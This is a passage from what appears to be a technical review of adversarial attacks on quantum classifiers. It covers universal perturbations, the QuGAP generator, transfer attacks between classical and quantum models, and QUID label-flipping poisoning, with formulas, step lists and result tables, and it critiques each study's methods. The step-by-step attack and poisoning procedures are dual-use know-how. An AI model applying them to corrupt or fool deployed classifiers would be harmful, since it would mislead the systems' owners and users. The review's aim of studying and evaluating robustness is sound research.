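The ε in this experiment also differs from the distance ε in Theorem 1. Anil and colleagues, who later reimplemented the method, used ε as a cap on the angle of each rotation gate. If Gong and Deng did the same, turning each of eight qubits by 0.18 radians produces a unitary about 4.0 away from the identity in Hilbert–Schmidt distance, or about nine times the 0.45 that the theorem requires for eight classifiers on random states. In that case, the simulation used a much larger change and still fooled a smaller share of inputs than the theorem guarantees for random states, which is further evidence that the theorem is a poor guide to real datasets.

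### One unitary perturbation for many inputs

Gong and Deng constructed a universal perturbation by applying the same layer of gates to every input and attacking one classifier at a time. This required a larger change. They show images of the digits 1 and 9 that fool one of the convolutional classifiers after the same perturbation, with a fidelity of only about 78%. They acknowledge that the change is visible, although the digits remain readable.

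On the Ising states, accuracy fell quickly as the perturbation grew and then stayed at about 0.5, while the loss kept rising. Accuracy depends only on which class has the higher probability, so once an answer is wrong, raising its probability further increases the loss without changing the accuracy.

Gong and Deng consider the plateau consistent with the first inequality of their Theorem 2, which limits the error after a fixed unitary perturbation. But that inequality limits the error to near the classifier's ordinary error rate (at most 19% in the earlier example), far below the 50% in the simulation. A more plausible explanation is that the perturbation moves every state into one phase, which is the correct label for half of them. Results from Anil and colleagues, discussed below, support this explanation.

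### One perturbation for two tasks

Qiu (2023), in *Universal adversarial perturbations for multiple classification tasks with quantum classifiers*, asked whether a single perturbation could work across unrelated tasks. The experiment used one circuit that performs both tasks with the same parameters, although Qiu describes the target as two classifiers. The circuit, which has 12 qubits and 20 layers, first learned to tell the digit 1 from 9, and then images of hands from breasts in a medical dataset.

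Training on a second task usually destroys what a model learned in the first. To prevent this, Qiu used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to the parameters that matter most for the first task:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_{A,i})².

Here L_B is the loss on the second task, θ_{A,i} is the value of parameter i after the first task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. F_i comes from the Fisher information matrix and estimates how sensitive the first task is to parameter i. With λ = 750, the merged classifier reached 94.5% on the digits and 92.0% on the medical images.

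For the attack, Qiu averaged the gradient of the loss over 400 test images, 200 from each task, and kept only the signs. The algorithm then adds the same small step to every image 30 times, clipping negative values and rescaling to length 1 after each step. Qiu calls this qBIM, but the published algorithm computes the gradient only once, on the unaltered images, so the direction never changes. Qiu repeated the experiment with a convolutional circuit, and again using quantum states from two phases of a more complex spin chain for the second task.

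| Circuit and second task | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on second task | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered circuit, medical images | 94.5% → 24.5% | 92.0% → 32.5% | 0.79 |
| Convolutional circuit, medical images | 92.1% → 31.5% | 89.7% → 36.5% | 0.82 |
| Layered circuit, quantum states | 98.6% → 4% | 97.5% → 36.5% | 0.63 |

These are large drops, but they do not show that one perturbation can fool two independently trained classifiers. In the merged circuit, both tasks share every gate and the same output qubit, so a change that disturbs one task may well disturb the other. Qiu also computed and scored the perturbation on the same 400 images, so its effect on new images is unknown.

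The merged classifier was also easy to fool. Its loss before the attack was about 0.62, close to the loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, for a classifier that gives both classes a probability of one half. A loss of 0.62 corresponds to a typical probability of only 54% for the correct class, which leaves a gap of about 0.08 between the two classes. With that gap, the robustness guarantee from the previous section holds only while the fidelity stays above 0.998. After the attack, the examples that Qiu shows barely crossed the decision boundary, with a probability of 51% to 52% for the wrong label.

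In all three runs, performance dropped more on the digits than on the second task. Qiu suggests that the classifier lost some important parameters for the first task during the second round of training. But the classifier learned the digits first every time, so the experiments can't separate the effect of training order from that of the dataset.

### A trained generator for additive perturbations

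QuGAP, the framework of Anil and colleagues, trains a second model to produce the perturbation. Its additive version uses an ordinary neural network as the generator and proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker feeds a random vector z of 256 numbers to the generator, which has three hidden layers and outputs one number per pixel.
2. The attacker scales the output so that no pixel changes by more than ε.
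3. The attacker adds the result to a training image, clips negative pixels, rescales the image to length 1 and encodes it as amplitudes.
4. The classifier computes its class probabilities, and these give the "fooling loss". For an untargeted attack this is the negative of the cross-entropy, so it falls as the classifier's errors grow.
5. The attacker computes the gradient of the fooling loss and updates the generator, leaving the classifier unchanged.

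The attacker repeats all five steps over the training images for ten epochs, always with the same z, and then feeds z to the trained generator to obtain the universal perturbation. With z fixed, the generator has only one output, so training it is a flexible way to search for a single vector of 256 numbers. The attacker needs the classifier's parameters, or at least measured gradients, while training the generator but not afterwards. Anil and colleagues call this a semi-white-box attack.

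Anil and colleagues tested the method on 16×16 images of digits and clothing, with two or four classes. The quantum classifiers had 10 to 60 layers. Before the attack, they reached about 100% accuracy on two digits and 94% on four. On clothing, they reached 94% with two classes and 88% with four. The researchers generated ten perturbations for each setting. The misclassification rate, which counts only images that the classifier got right before the attack, rose with ε and then levelled off at about 50% for two classes and 75% for four.

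These levels follow from what happens when the classifier gives every input the same label. If k classes are equally common, that label is correct for 1/k of the inputs and wrong for the rest, so a perfect classifier ends up with a misclassification rate of

1 − 1/k = (k − 1)/k.

A strong additive attack has this effect because, as the previous section explained, a long enough perturbation p moves every input into p's class. Anil and colleagues also ran attacks targeted at a single class on the four-class tasks and found misclassification rates similar to those of the untargeted attacks, which fits this explanation.

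The level (k − 1)/k is not an upper limit, however. With two classes, let A be the difference between the matrices that give the class probabilities, so that the sign of x†Ax determines the label of an input x. Adding p to the input changes this to

(x + p)†A(x + p) = x†Ax + 2 Re(x†Ap) + p†Ap.

Rescaling the image divides the expression by a positive number, so it cannot change the sign. The last term is the same for all inputs and dominates when p is long. The middle term depends on the input, and when p has moderate length, it can push the two classes in opposite directions. An additive attack can then make the classifier mislabel more than half of the inputs. Qiu's attack, for example, reduced accuracy on two-class tasks to well below 50%, which is impossible if every input gets the same label and the classes are equally common.

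### A quantum generator for unitary perturbations

The unitary version of QuGAP replaces the neural network with a quantum circuit that acts on the encoded state. Gong and Deng had kept their perturbation small by allowing only single-qubit gates close to the identity. For 6 qubits, such a layer has at most 18 adjustable angles, whereas an arbitrary unitary on 6 qubits has about 4,000. Anil and colleagues removed the restriction on the gates and added a penalty on the loss of fidelity:

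L = L_fool + α(1 − F)².

At each training step, the generator changes the input state |ψ⟩ into |φ⟩ = U|ψ⟩. The attacker computes the fidelity F between the two states, passes |φ⟩ through the classifier to obtain the fooling loss, and updates the generator's gates to reduce the total loss. A larger α favours smaller changes to the state over more classification errors. *Adversarial Robustness of Partitioned Quantum Classifiers* (2025) presents fidelity penalties and local gates near the identity as the two usual ways to limit a unitary attack.

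Anil and colleagues first optimised over all unitary matrices directly to find out what is possible in principle. After each gradient step, they used the matrix's singular value decomposition to replace it with the nearest unitary one. They then repeated the experiment with circuits as generators, using 30 layers for Ising states and 200 for 8×8 digits. The target classifiers had 10 layers and clean accuracies of about 92% on the Ising states and 99% on the digits. The table gives the misclassification rates for a range of minimum average fidelities.

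| Minimum average fidelity | Ising, QuGAP | Ising, qBIM | Digits, QuGAP | Digits, qBIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10.54% | 3.18% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 54.88% | 6.37% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 54.88% | 9.44% | 12.56% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 54.88% | 13.39% | 36.65% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 54.88% | 16.68% | 50.78% | 0.05% |
| 0.70 | 54.88% | 23.27% | 54.97% | 0.15% |

QuGAP clearly outperforms qBIM on the Ising states, and on the digits once the fidelity drops to 0.85. At 0.90 and above, neither method fools the digit classifier. Gong and Deng fooled a classifier on two images with one perturbation, but qBIM's near-total failure on the digits suggests that such successes may be rare, although the image sizes and classifiers differ.

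The constant 54.88% on the Ising states looks like the same one-class effect as in the additive attacks. The test set has 1,000 states, half from each phase. If the classifier originally gets all 500 states of one phase right and 411 of the other, its accuracy is 91.1%. If the perturbation then makes it assign every state to the second phase, the misclassification rate is 500/911, or 54.88%, and the accuracy is 50%, as in Gong and Deng's simulation. This breakdown is a guess, but it would explain why allowing a lower fidelity brings no further gain.

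On the digits, direct optimisation over unitary matrices brought the misclassification rate close to 100%, but at much lower fidelity. A unitary attack can reverse labels, but it is difficult to do this while keeping the fidelity high. In the simplest case, the classifier is a circuit V that reads the label from one of the encoded qubits. The attacker applies V to the input, flips the readout qubit with an X gate and undoes V. When the classifier applies V again, it produces the original output with the readout qubit flipped, so every answer is reversed.

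More gates alone did not improve qBIM. Anil and colleagues tried it with 4 to 20 layers and found no benefit at equal fidelity, because the angles in each layer had to be smaller to keep the whole perturbation close to the identity. QuGAP's generator did improve with depth, and this makes the method expensive. The rule that Anil and colleagues used to choose the number of layers for n qubits, with d = 2ⁿ, is

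layers ≥ d² / (3n).

It gives 22 layers for 4 qubits and 69 for 5, so the 30-layer generator suggests an Ising chain of only four spins. For 6 qubits it gives 228, slightly more than the 200 they used on the digits, and for the 12 qubits in Qiu's experiments it would give about 466,000. Circuits with fewer layers may exist for particular datasets, but the number of layers this method needs grows exponentially with the number of qubits, while the concentration theorems suggest that larger classifiers should be easier to fool.

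The attack also requires extensive access, since the attacker inserts a 200-layer circuit between the encoder and a 10-layer classifier. Someone with that much control over the quantum computer could replace the input state or alter the output instead.

### Are these perturbations small?

Because fidelities (F) near 1 can seem reassuring, the table below converts them into the distance between the original and altered states, both of length 1, and the best possible probability of telling the two apart from a single copy. This probability is (1 + √(1 − F))/2, compared with 50% for guessing. It is optimistic for a defender because it assumes both states are known.

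| Attack | Fidelity | Distance | Chance of telling the states apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and Deng, one digit against eight classifiers | 0.96 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Anil and colleagues, Ising states | 0.90 | 0.32 | 66% |
| Qiu, digits and medical images | 0.79 | 0.47 | 73% |
| Gong and Deng, one perturbation for digits | 0.78 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Anil and colleagues, digits | 0.75 | 0.52 | 75% |

Only the first of these changes is small by most standards, and it is tailored to a single image. The universal perturbations change the state by a third to a half of its length. At a fidelity of 0.90, the chance of telling the original and perturbed states apart rises from 66% with one copy to 90% with ten. The robustness guarantee from the previous section still protects inputs with a gap above 0.63 between the two classes at that fidelity, but at 0.75 it protects no input, however confident the classifier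 is. The fidelities from Anil and colleagues are averages, so some states may have changed much more.

The conversion assumes the squared definition of fidelity, which Anil and colleagues use. Gong and Deng omit the square in their proof. If they also omitted it in their simulations, their fidelities of 96% and 78% would become 92% and 61% under the squared definition, and their universal perturbation would be the largest in the table.

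Limits on individual pixels can be just as misleading. Qiu reports a total perturbation strength of 0.02, but the circuit receives 4,096 amplitudes whose root-mean-square size is only 1/64, or about 0.016. If the 0.02 applies to each amplitude, the perturbation before clipping is 1.28 times as long as the input. Anil and colleagues illustrate their additive attack at ε = 0.30, which over 256 pixels allows a perturbation of length 4.8, about the length of an image with 25 fully bright pixels on a black background.

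Gong and Deng attribute the size of their perturbations to the small number of qubits and expect smaller perturbations to suffice for larger classifiers. Published results have not yet confirmed this. Going from 8 to 12 qubits would reduce the distance in Theorem 1 by a factor of four, but Qiu's 12-qubit attack has about the same fidelity as Gong and Deng's 8-qubit attack. The two studies' tasks and methods differ too much for a proper comparison. A better test would apply one attack to the same images at several resolutions, with classifiers of similar accuracy and confidence, and report the fidelity needed for a fixed misclassification rate on new images.

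## Simulations of attacks transferred between models

The attacks described so far use the gradient of the classifier they target. A transferred attack needs only the gradient of a surrogate model, which can be a classical neural network because classical and quantum models can take the same altered image as input. Most transfer studies compute a separate perturbation for each image, so their attacks are not universal.

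Success depends partly on how well the gradients of the two models agree. In an FGSM attack, the attacker moves feature i by ε in the direction sᵢ (+1 or −1) given by the surrogate. If gᵢ is the target's gradient, the target's loss changes by about

ε Σᵢ sᵢgᵢ = (2a − 1) · ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|,

where a is the share of the target's total gradient, in absolute value, on features where the two signs agree. A white-box attack has a = 1. Suppose the target's gradient has sizes 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 on four pixels and the signs agree on the first two. Then a is 0.6, and the transferred attack has a fifth of the white-box effect. An unrelated pattern has an a of about one half and does little. The formula holds only for small perturbations, but it shows that an attack can transfer either because the models agree or because the target is very sensitive.

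### From classical networks to quantum classifiers

Lu and colleagues attacked a quantum classifier that uses amplitude encoding to sort 16×16 images of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Their surrogates were a convolutional network with three convolutional layers, which classified 98.9% of clean test images correctly, and a feedforward network with two hidden layers, which classified 99.9% correctly. They computed the perturbations with FGSM, the basic iterative method (BIM) and the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries part of each step's direction into the next. All these attacks reduced the surrogates' accuracy to 1% or less.

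They measure transfer by the drop in the target's accuracy:

transfer ratio = clean accuracy − accuracy on the transferred examples.

For MIM on the convolutional network, the quantum classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 62.3%, a drop of 29.7 percentage points. Lu and colleagues conclude that roughly 29.7% of the adversarial examples transferred. But the classifier had already misclassified 8% of the images before the attack. If it still misclassified all of those afterwards, the attack fooled it on 29.7 of every 92 images that it had originally classified correctly, or 32.3%. The last column of the table gives this percentage for the other attacks, calculated in the same way.

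| Surrogate | Attack | Quantum accuracy under attack | Transfer ratio (points) | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | BIM | 66.4% | 25.6 | 27.8% |
| Convolutional | FGSM | 51.6% | 40.4 | 43.9% |
| Convolutional | MIM | 62.3% | 29.7 | 32.3% |
| Feedforward | BIM | 68.1% | 23.9 | 26.0% |
| Feedforward | FGSM | 56.8% | 35.2 | 38.3% |
| Feedforward | MIM | 59.9% | 32.1 | 34.9% |

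FGSM changed every pixel by 0.3, which is a large perturbation if brightness runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, it matches the additive attack that Anil and colleagues illustrate, and its norm before clipping is about that of a typical digit image. Adding an unrelated pattern of that size would reduce the fidelity between the original and perturbed encoded states to about one half. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the size of the change rather than its direction. Lu and colleagues do not report a test with random patterns of the same size, which would have separated the two effects. The size of the BIM attack is uncertain because the paper gives the number of steps as 50 in one place and ten in another. With a step of 0.01, each pixel could change by up to 0.5 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

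*Benchmarking Adversarially Robust Quantum Machine Learning at Scale* (West, Erfani and colleagues, 2022) reached a more favourable conclusion about quantum classifiers. All the images were full-size. The quantum classifiers used 10 qubits to sort handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (FMNIST) into ten classes each, and 12 qubits to tell ships from trucks in colour photographs from CIFAR and recognise black hair in those from Celeb-A. They used amplitude encoding followed by 200, 500 or 1,000 layers of gates. The classical models were a small convolutional network and ResNet18, a widely used deeper one.

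West and colleagues attacked the convolutional network with PGD at increasing strengths and gave the altered images to the other models. ResNet18's accuracy fell almost as quickly as that of the network under attack. The 200-layer quantum classifier kept what they call "reasonable accuracies" even when the attack could change each pixel by more than 0.2. They found similar trends with FGSM and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks. They present the results as curves over 250 test images per dataset.

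The two groups may disagree less than their wording suggests. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, FGSM reduced the convolutional network's accuracy to 0.6% and the quantum classifier's to 51.6%. They were surprised that so many examples transferred between such different models. West and colleagues would probably have interpreted the same numbers as a sign that the quantum classifier was resistant.

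Wendlinger, Tscharke and Debus (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Adversarial Robustness for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*, tested whether the encoding matters. Their dataset consists of 16×16 images of four simple shapes made of bars, such as a minus and a plus sign. They compared four models:

- An amplitude-encoded circuit with 8 qubits and 32 layers.
- A "re-upload" circuit of the same size, which uses the pixels as rotation angles. Each gate takes three pixels, and the circuit reads the whole image three times in the course of its 32 layers. It multiplies every pixel by a trainable weight before using it.
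- A small convolutional network with 1,024 parameters.
- A "Fourier network", a classical model that adds up sines and cosines of weighted sums of the pixels.

The Fourier network imitates the re-upload circuit. Rotating a qubit by an angle wx produces sines and cosines of that angle, and further rotations combine these into new frequencies, so the circuit's output is a sum of the form

f(x) = Σ_w [a_w cos(w·x) + b_w sin(w·x)].

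A re-upload circuit can contain an enormous number of frequencies w. The Fourier network learns only 32 of them.

Wendlinger and colleagues computed PGD perturbations of at most 0.1 per pixel for 100 images on each of four models and tested them on the other three. Attacks from the Fourier network reduced the re-upload circuit's accuracy by about 50 percentage points. This transfer ratio was higher than any in the study by Lu and colleagues, even though the pixel change was a third of that in their FGSM attack. The amplitude-encoded circuit kept a high accuracy against attacks from all the other models. All four models had a validation accuracy of at least 99%, so differences in clean accuracy cannot explain these results.

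Anil and colleagues found that universal perturbations computed on classical networks failed on their quantum classifiers, which also use amplitude encoding. *RobQuNNs* (2024), by contrast, reports strong transfer in both directions for quanvolutional networks. In these hybrid models, a small quantum circuit processes patches of the image and classical layers then classify the result.

### From quantum classifiers to classical networks

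West and colleagues also computed attacks on the 200-layer quantum classifier and tested the altered images on the two classical networks. Both networks failed on all four datasets. Attacks therefore transferred easily from quantum to classical models, but mostly did not transfer in the other direction.

The attacks on the classical networks produced fine patterns that mean nothing to a person. The attacks on the quantum classifier filled the gap between the legs of a pair of trousers, added sleeves to a T-shirt, or lightened and darkened people's hair. West and colleagues argue that such changes carry real information about the classes, and that this is why they also mislead classical networks.

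If this is right, it also weakens the result. An adversarial example is supposed to keep its true label, but West and colleagues say that filling in the gap between the legs would change the true label if the perturbation were strong enough. At high strengths, a classical network that no longer classifies the image as trousers may therefore be correct. Counting these cases as failures would require checking that people still give the altered images their original labels, and the paper reports no such check.

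In Wendlinger and colleagues' experiments, attacks crafted against the amplitude-encoded circuit had little effect on any other model. The two studies agree that attacks from classical networks mostly fail against amplitude-encoded circuits, but they disagree about how well attacks transfer in the opposite direction. Attacks crafted against Wendlinger and colleagues' re-upload circuit did transfer to classical networks, although they hurt the Fourier network less than attacks crafted against the Fourier network hurt the re-upload circuit.

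Transfer also depended on how the surrogate was trained. When Wendlinger and colleagues trained the re-upload circuit for 100 epochs instead of 20, its perturbations became noisier and fooled the Fourier network less often. Penalising large encoding weights during training had the opposite effect. Large weights allow the circuit's output to change rapidly with small changes in single pixels, and these rapid changes are probably specific to one trained model. The upper bound on the circuit's sensitivity rose from 73 to 106 with longer training, which fits this explanation, though such bounds can be far above the true sensitivity.

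### Between quantum classifiers

Lu and colleagues expected attacks made on a quantum surrogate to transfer to a quantum target much better than attacks made on a classical surrogate, but they left testing this to others. Gong and Deng ran a transfer test with three of their eight classifiers: a quantum convolutional network with 44 parameters and two layered circuits with 144 and 225. The three models identified the phase of Ising states with accuracies between 91.7% and 93.0%. The attacker knew one model completely and had the data used to train all three.

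The share of states that fooled all three classifiers grew roughly linearly with perturbation strength, as it did in the white-box test, but was noticeably smaller. Gong and Deng show this as a curve and do not state the values.

This measure makes transfer look weaker than it is for each target separately. For example, if the attack always fools the known classifier and independently fools each of the other two half the time, only a quarter of the states fool all three. On the other hand, the curve includes the states that fooled all three before any attack, which were at least 5% of the test states.

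Attacks also transfer more easily on this task because the Ising states lie on a single curve, so every accurate classifier must put its boundary near the same point on it. A small perturbation can move states close to this point across the boundaries of several classifiers. Images of digits or clothing vary in many more directions, so the boundaries of accurate classifiers can differ more.

West and colleagues tested whether attacks on image classification transfer between quantum classifiers. Attacks on the 200-layer circuit also reduced the accuracy of a separately trained 500-layer circuit on all four datasets, but the drop was smaller than the one that attacks on the convolutional network caused in ResNet18. They suggest that transfer may be weaker because the two circuits share a design. This explanation is hard to follow, because a shared design should make transfer easier.

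Both of these tests gave the surrogate and target the same form of input. Wendlinger and colleagues used different forms, and attacks barely transferred in either direction between their re-upload and amplitude-encoded circuits. The two circuits had the same number of qubits and layers and the same pattern of gates, and differed mainly in how they encoded the image. In this experiment, the encoding affected transfer more than whether a model was quantum.

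### Why the results disagree

| Direction | Encoding of the quantum model | Study | Largest change per pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical to quantum | Amplitude | Lu and colleagues | 0.3 with FGSM | Accuracy falls by 35 to 40 points |
| Classical to quantum | Amplitude | West and colleagues | Above 0.2 | Accuracy mostly holds |
| Classical to quantum | Amplitude | Wendlinger and colleagues | 0.1 | Accuracy stays high |
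| Classical to quantum | Re-upload | Wendlinger and colleagues | 0.1 | Accuracy falls by about 50 points |
| Quantum to classical | Amplitude | West and colleagues | Above 0.2 | Both networks fail |
| Quantum to classical | Amplitude | Wendlinger and colleagues | 0.1 | Little effect |
| Quantum to classical | Re-upload | Wendlinger and colleagues | 0.1 | Attacks transfer |
| Quantum to quantum | Amplitude to amplitude | West and colleagues | Above 0.2 | Attacks transfer, less than between classical networks |
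| Quantum to quantum | Re-upload to amplitude and back | Wendlinger and colleagues | 0.1 | Little effect |

The encoding explains much of this pattern. With amplitude encoding, every average that the circuit measures has the quadratic form already used for additive perturbations,

f(x) = x†Ax / ‖x‖²,

where the matrix A depends on the trained gates. Adding layers changes A but never makes f anything other than a quadratic function of the rescaled pixels. This may be why West and colleagues gained little accuracy or robustness by going from 200 to 1,000 layers. A re-upload circuit has no such limit. It can learn large weights and high frequencies, which allow its output to change quickly from one image to a similar one. A convolutional network can also respond sharply to small changes, and the Fourier network has the same mathematical form as the re-upload circuit. It is therefore unsurprising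 that attacks pass between these three models more easily than to a quadratic one.

Attack strength explains some of the remaining differences. By the formula at the start of this section, a poorly aligned attack can still succeed if it is large enough. An attack with a = 0.6 needs about five times the ε of a white-box attack to change the loss by the same amount. This fits the results for amplitude-encoded circuits, whose accuracy barely changed under classical attacks at ε = 0.1 but dropped substantially at 0.3. Strength cannot be the whole explanation, because West and colleagues tested attacks above 0.2 and still found considerable resistance. Fair comparisons would report the full curve of accuracy against ε for both the attack and a random pattern of the same size.

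Clean accuracy complicates the comparison by West and colleagues. The table shows how their models performed before any attack.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | ResNet18 | Quantum, 200 layers | Quantum, 500 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ten classes | 100% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 91.6% |
| Clothing, ten classes | 93.2% | 90.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Ships and trucks | 94.4% | 84.0% | 76.4% | 81.2% |
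| Black hair or not | 81.6% | 78.8% | 76.8% | 78.0% |

An attack can lower accuracy by fewer points when the model is less accurate to begin with. On clothing, an attack that reduced every model to guessing would produce a transfer ratio of 83 points for the convolutional network but only 64 for the quantum classifiers. On ships and trucks, the 200-layer circuit starts 26 points above guessing.

Ships and trucks may be a better test than hair colour, even though all four models have similar accuracies on the hair task. Only about a quarter of the people in Celeb-A are labelled as having black hair. If West and colleagues did not balance the classes, a model that always answered "no" would score about 76%, almost as much as the quantum classifiers, and no perturbation could change its answers. The perturbations of hair colour suggest that the quantum models had learned something, but the models'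 accuracy doesn't show how much. On ships and trucks, ResNet18 is only 7.6 points more accurate than the 200-layer circuit, so the difference in clean accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why ResNet18 failed under transferred attacks while the circuit largely resisted them.

Downsampling the images can also weaken a transferred attack. Lu and colleagues trained their classical networks on "the original MNIST dataset", whose images have 28×28 pixels, but their quantum classifier read 16×16 images. If they computed the perturbations at full size, downsampling averaged neighbouring pixels and removed some of the perturbations' fine detail. The transfer ratios would then understate what an attacker could achieve by including the downsampling in the surrogate. West and colleagues avoided this problem by encoding the images at full size.

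Shared classical layers may also explain the strong transfer of attacks to and from quanvolutional networks. The classical part of such a model can learn the same sensitivities as an ordinary network, whatever the quantum circuit does. To test this, researchers could replace the quantum circuit with a fixed classical filter and measure transfer again. If the results stayed the same, they would provide little evidence about quantum models.

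### Do quantum models learn different features?

West and colleagues conclude from the one-sided transfer that their quantum classifiers learn features that classical networks do not detect. They propose a category of "classically intractable features", which attacks on classical models cannot target, and suggest that this could make quantum models more robust than classical ones.

Several results count against this interpretation, at least as a general claim about quantum models. Attacks from the Fourier network halved the accuracy of the re-upload circuit, so one kind of quantum classifier shares exploitable weaknesses with a classical model. Wendlinger and colleagues also did not reproduce the meaningful look of the perturbations, using a dataset designed to make such patterns easy to judge. To turn a vertical bar with an arm on the right into a plus sign, an attack should add an arm on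 the left. All the attacks did this, but those on the quantum models also added noise elsewhere. The perturbations were noisiest for the amplitude-encoded circuit, which is the closest to the models of West and colleagues, while those for the classical networks were concentrated where the new arm belonged.

The quadratic form of amplitude-encoded classifiers offers a simpler explanation for both observations. For an image x of length 1 with real pixel values, the gradient of f is

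∇f(x) = 2(Ax − (x†Ax)x),

taking A to be real and symmetric. The perturbation follows the signs of this gradient, which is a fixed linear transformation of the image itself plus a multiple of the image. If A varies smoothly from pixel to pixel, the result is a smooth pattern related to the object in the picture, such as a sleeve or a filled gap. Nothing about this requires quantum physics.

The same formula allows noisy perturbations. At pixel i, the first term is Σ_j A_ij x_j. If pixel i is dark in every training image, the entries A_ij never affect the training loss, and training limits them only indirectly, through the circuit's structure. The classifier may then react strongly to changes in that pixel without any basis in the training data. The synthetic dataset contains simple shapes, so it probably has more such pixels than the datasets of photographs or clothing. This might explain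 why the amplitude-encoded circuit produced noise in one study and recognisable objects in the other, but neither group tested it.

West and colleagues give further evidence that meaningful perturbations are not specific to quantum models. When they trained the classical convolutional network on adversarial examples, the perturbations that attacked it also began to show larger, more systematic patterns. They note that earlier work on classical networks found the same. They consider it remarkable that the quantum classifiers show this behaviour after ordinary training, but a restricted or smooth classical model might too. Their quantum classifier for clothing had 6,000 parameters, compared with about a million for the convolutional network and ten million for ResNet18.

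The experiments lacked a control: a classical classifier with the same quadratic form. For 10 qubits, A has 1,024 × 1,024 entries per measured qubit, which an ordinary computer handles easily. If such a model resisted attacks transferred from convolutional networks equally well, the resistance would come from the form of the function. If it did not, the restrictions the circuit places on A would be worth examining. In either case, a classical computer can compute the features in these experiments, since West and colleagues computed all of them in simulation. Their argument could still apply to future circuits too large to simulate.

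### Resistance to transfer and robustness

A classifier can resist every attack transferred from a certain surrogate and still be easy to fool. The amplitude-encoded circuit of Wendlinger and colleagues withstood all transferred attacks, but its accuracy fell sharply when they computed the perturbations on the circuit itself. The 200-layer classifiers of West and colleagues also failed quickly under white-box attack. The transferred attacks missed these weaknesses because the perturbations computed on classical surrogates changed the inputs in the wrong directions.

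The results of Lu and colleagues suggest how much the direction of the perturbation matters. In a white-box attack on a four-class classifier, BIM reduced accuracy to 23.7% while keeping an average fidelity of 0.943. A white-box FGSM attack reduced accuracy to zero at a fidelity of 0.528. The transferred FGSM attacks changed the image by a similar amount, by the rough estimate above, but only reduced accuracy to between 52% and 57%. A defender who tested only transferred attacks would greatly overestimate the classifier's robustness.

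An attacker can also choose a better surrogate. Attacks generated on West and colleagues' 200-layer circuit worked on their 500-layer circuit, so an attacker who knows or guesses the encoding can train a similar quantum classifier. Training one with 10 or 12 qubits doesn't require a quantum computer. However, all the surrogates in these studies were trained on the same dataset as their targets. An attacker without that data would have to collect similar examples, or send inputs to the target and train the surrogate on its outputs. Lu and colleagues describe the second method but did not use it in their transfer tests.

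For circuits too large to simulate, training a quantum surrogate would require a quantum computer, and classical surrogates might work less well. This is the strongest argument for the advantage that West and colleagues hope for. But a surrogate does not have to reproduce the target exactly. Attacks made with the Fourier network halved the accuracy of the re-upload circuit, although the network used only 32 frequencies, a tiny fraction of those available to the circuit. Researchers have yet to establish whether such approximate surrogates also work for larger circuits and harder tasks.

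An attacker unsure of the target's design could also combine surrogates. Gong and Deng made universal adversarial examples using a loss summed over several classifiers, all of them quantum. In principle, the sum could include a convolutional network, a re-upload circuit and an amplitude-encoded circuit. If such a mixed attack worked, it would also challenge defences that detect attacks by comparing the outputs of a classical and a quantum model.

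## Experiments with flipped training labels

Unlike the evasion attacks above, label flipping needs no gradient. The attacker only chooses which samples to relabel and which wrong labels to give them. Most studies make both choices at random, which simulates annotation errors as much as deliberate attacks. QUID, an attack designed for quantum models, uses the encoded data to choose each wrong label.

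### How QUID chooses a label

In *Adversarial Data Poisoning Attacks on Quantum Machine Learning in the NISQ Era*, Kundu and Ghosh (2024) consider a customer who sends training data and a circuit to a quantum cloud provider. The attacker is a malicious insider at the provider or an intruder in its systems. This grey-box attacker can read and change the training data and knows the encoding circuit, but does not need to know the training procedure. Assuming that the attacker knows the encoding circuit is mild, because the customer has to tell the provider how to encode the data.

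QUID then works as follows:

1. The attacker splits the training set into a share ε to poison and a clean remainder.
2. The attacker runs the encoding circuit on all samples and obtains a density matrix for each.
3. For each sample to be poisoned, the attacker computes the average distance between its density matrix and those of the clean samples in each class.
4. The sample receives the label of the class with the largest average distance.

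The distance is the Frobenius norm of the difference between two density matrices, the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. For two pure states with fidelity F, it equals √(2 − 2F). Suppose a sample has a fidelity of 0.8 with every state in class A, 0.5 with every state in B, 0.3 with C and 0.1 with D. The distances are 0.63, 1.00, 1.18 and 1.34, so QUID labels the sample D, the most distant class.

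This works only if the encoding keeps samples of the same class close together. To check this without a trained circuit, Kundu and Ghosh gave samples the label of the nearest class instead of the farthest and compared it with the true label. In simulations with noise, the labels matched for 92% of handwritten digits, 91% of clothing images, 86% of letters and 75% of Japanese characters.

QUID doesn't need a quantum computer for the encodings that most attack studies use, because an ordinary computer can calculate the fidelity between two samples directly from their features. With amplitude encoding and real features, the fidelity is the square of the cosine similarity of the feature vectors. With one R_Y rotation per feature, it is the product of cos²((xᵢ − yᵢ)/2) over the features. Kundu and Ghosh say QUID's main limitation is the work of reconstructing density matrices from measurements,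 which grows exponentially with the number of qubits, but this matters only for encodings too complex to simulate.

### Results on four classes

Kundu and Ghosh used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress data, to reduce each image to eight features. They encoded two features in each of four qubits, and the circuit passed its measured averages to an ordinary neural network layer. Each dataset had four classes, with 700 training and 300 test samples. The table gives the test accuracies without simulated noise.

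| Dataset | Clean | QUID, ratio 0.3 | QUID, ratio 0.5 | Random flips, ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 94.3% | 91.0% | 43.9% | 91.6% |
| Clothing | 85.0% | 75.0% | 31.9% | 83.3% |
| Japanese characters | 81.3% | 73.7% | 37.0% | 74.6% |
| Letters | 88.9% | 72.0% | 30.0% | 77.9% |

At a ratio of 0.3, the loss in accuracy ranges from 3 points on digits to 17 on letters. At 0.5, it is between 44 and 59 points, while random flips reduce accuracy by at most 11. The loss of up to 92% reported in the paper's abstract comes from a simulation with noise at a ratio of 0.7, where accuracy on digits fell from 93.3% to 1.0%.

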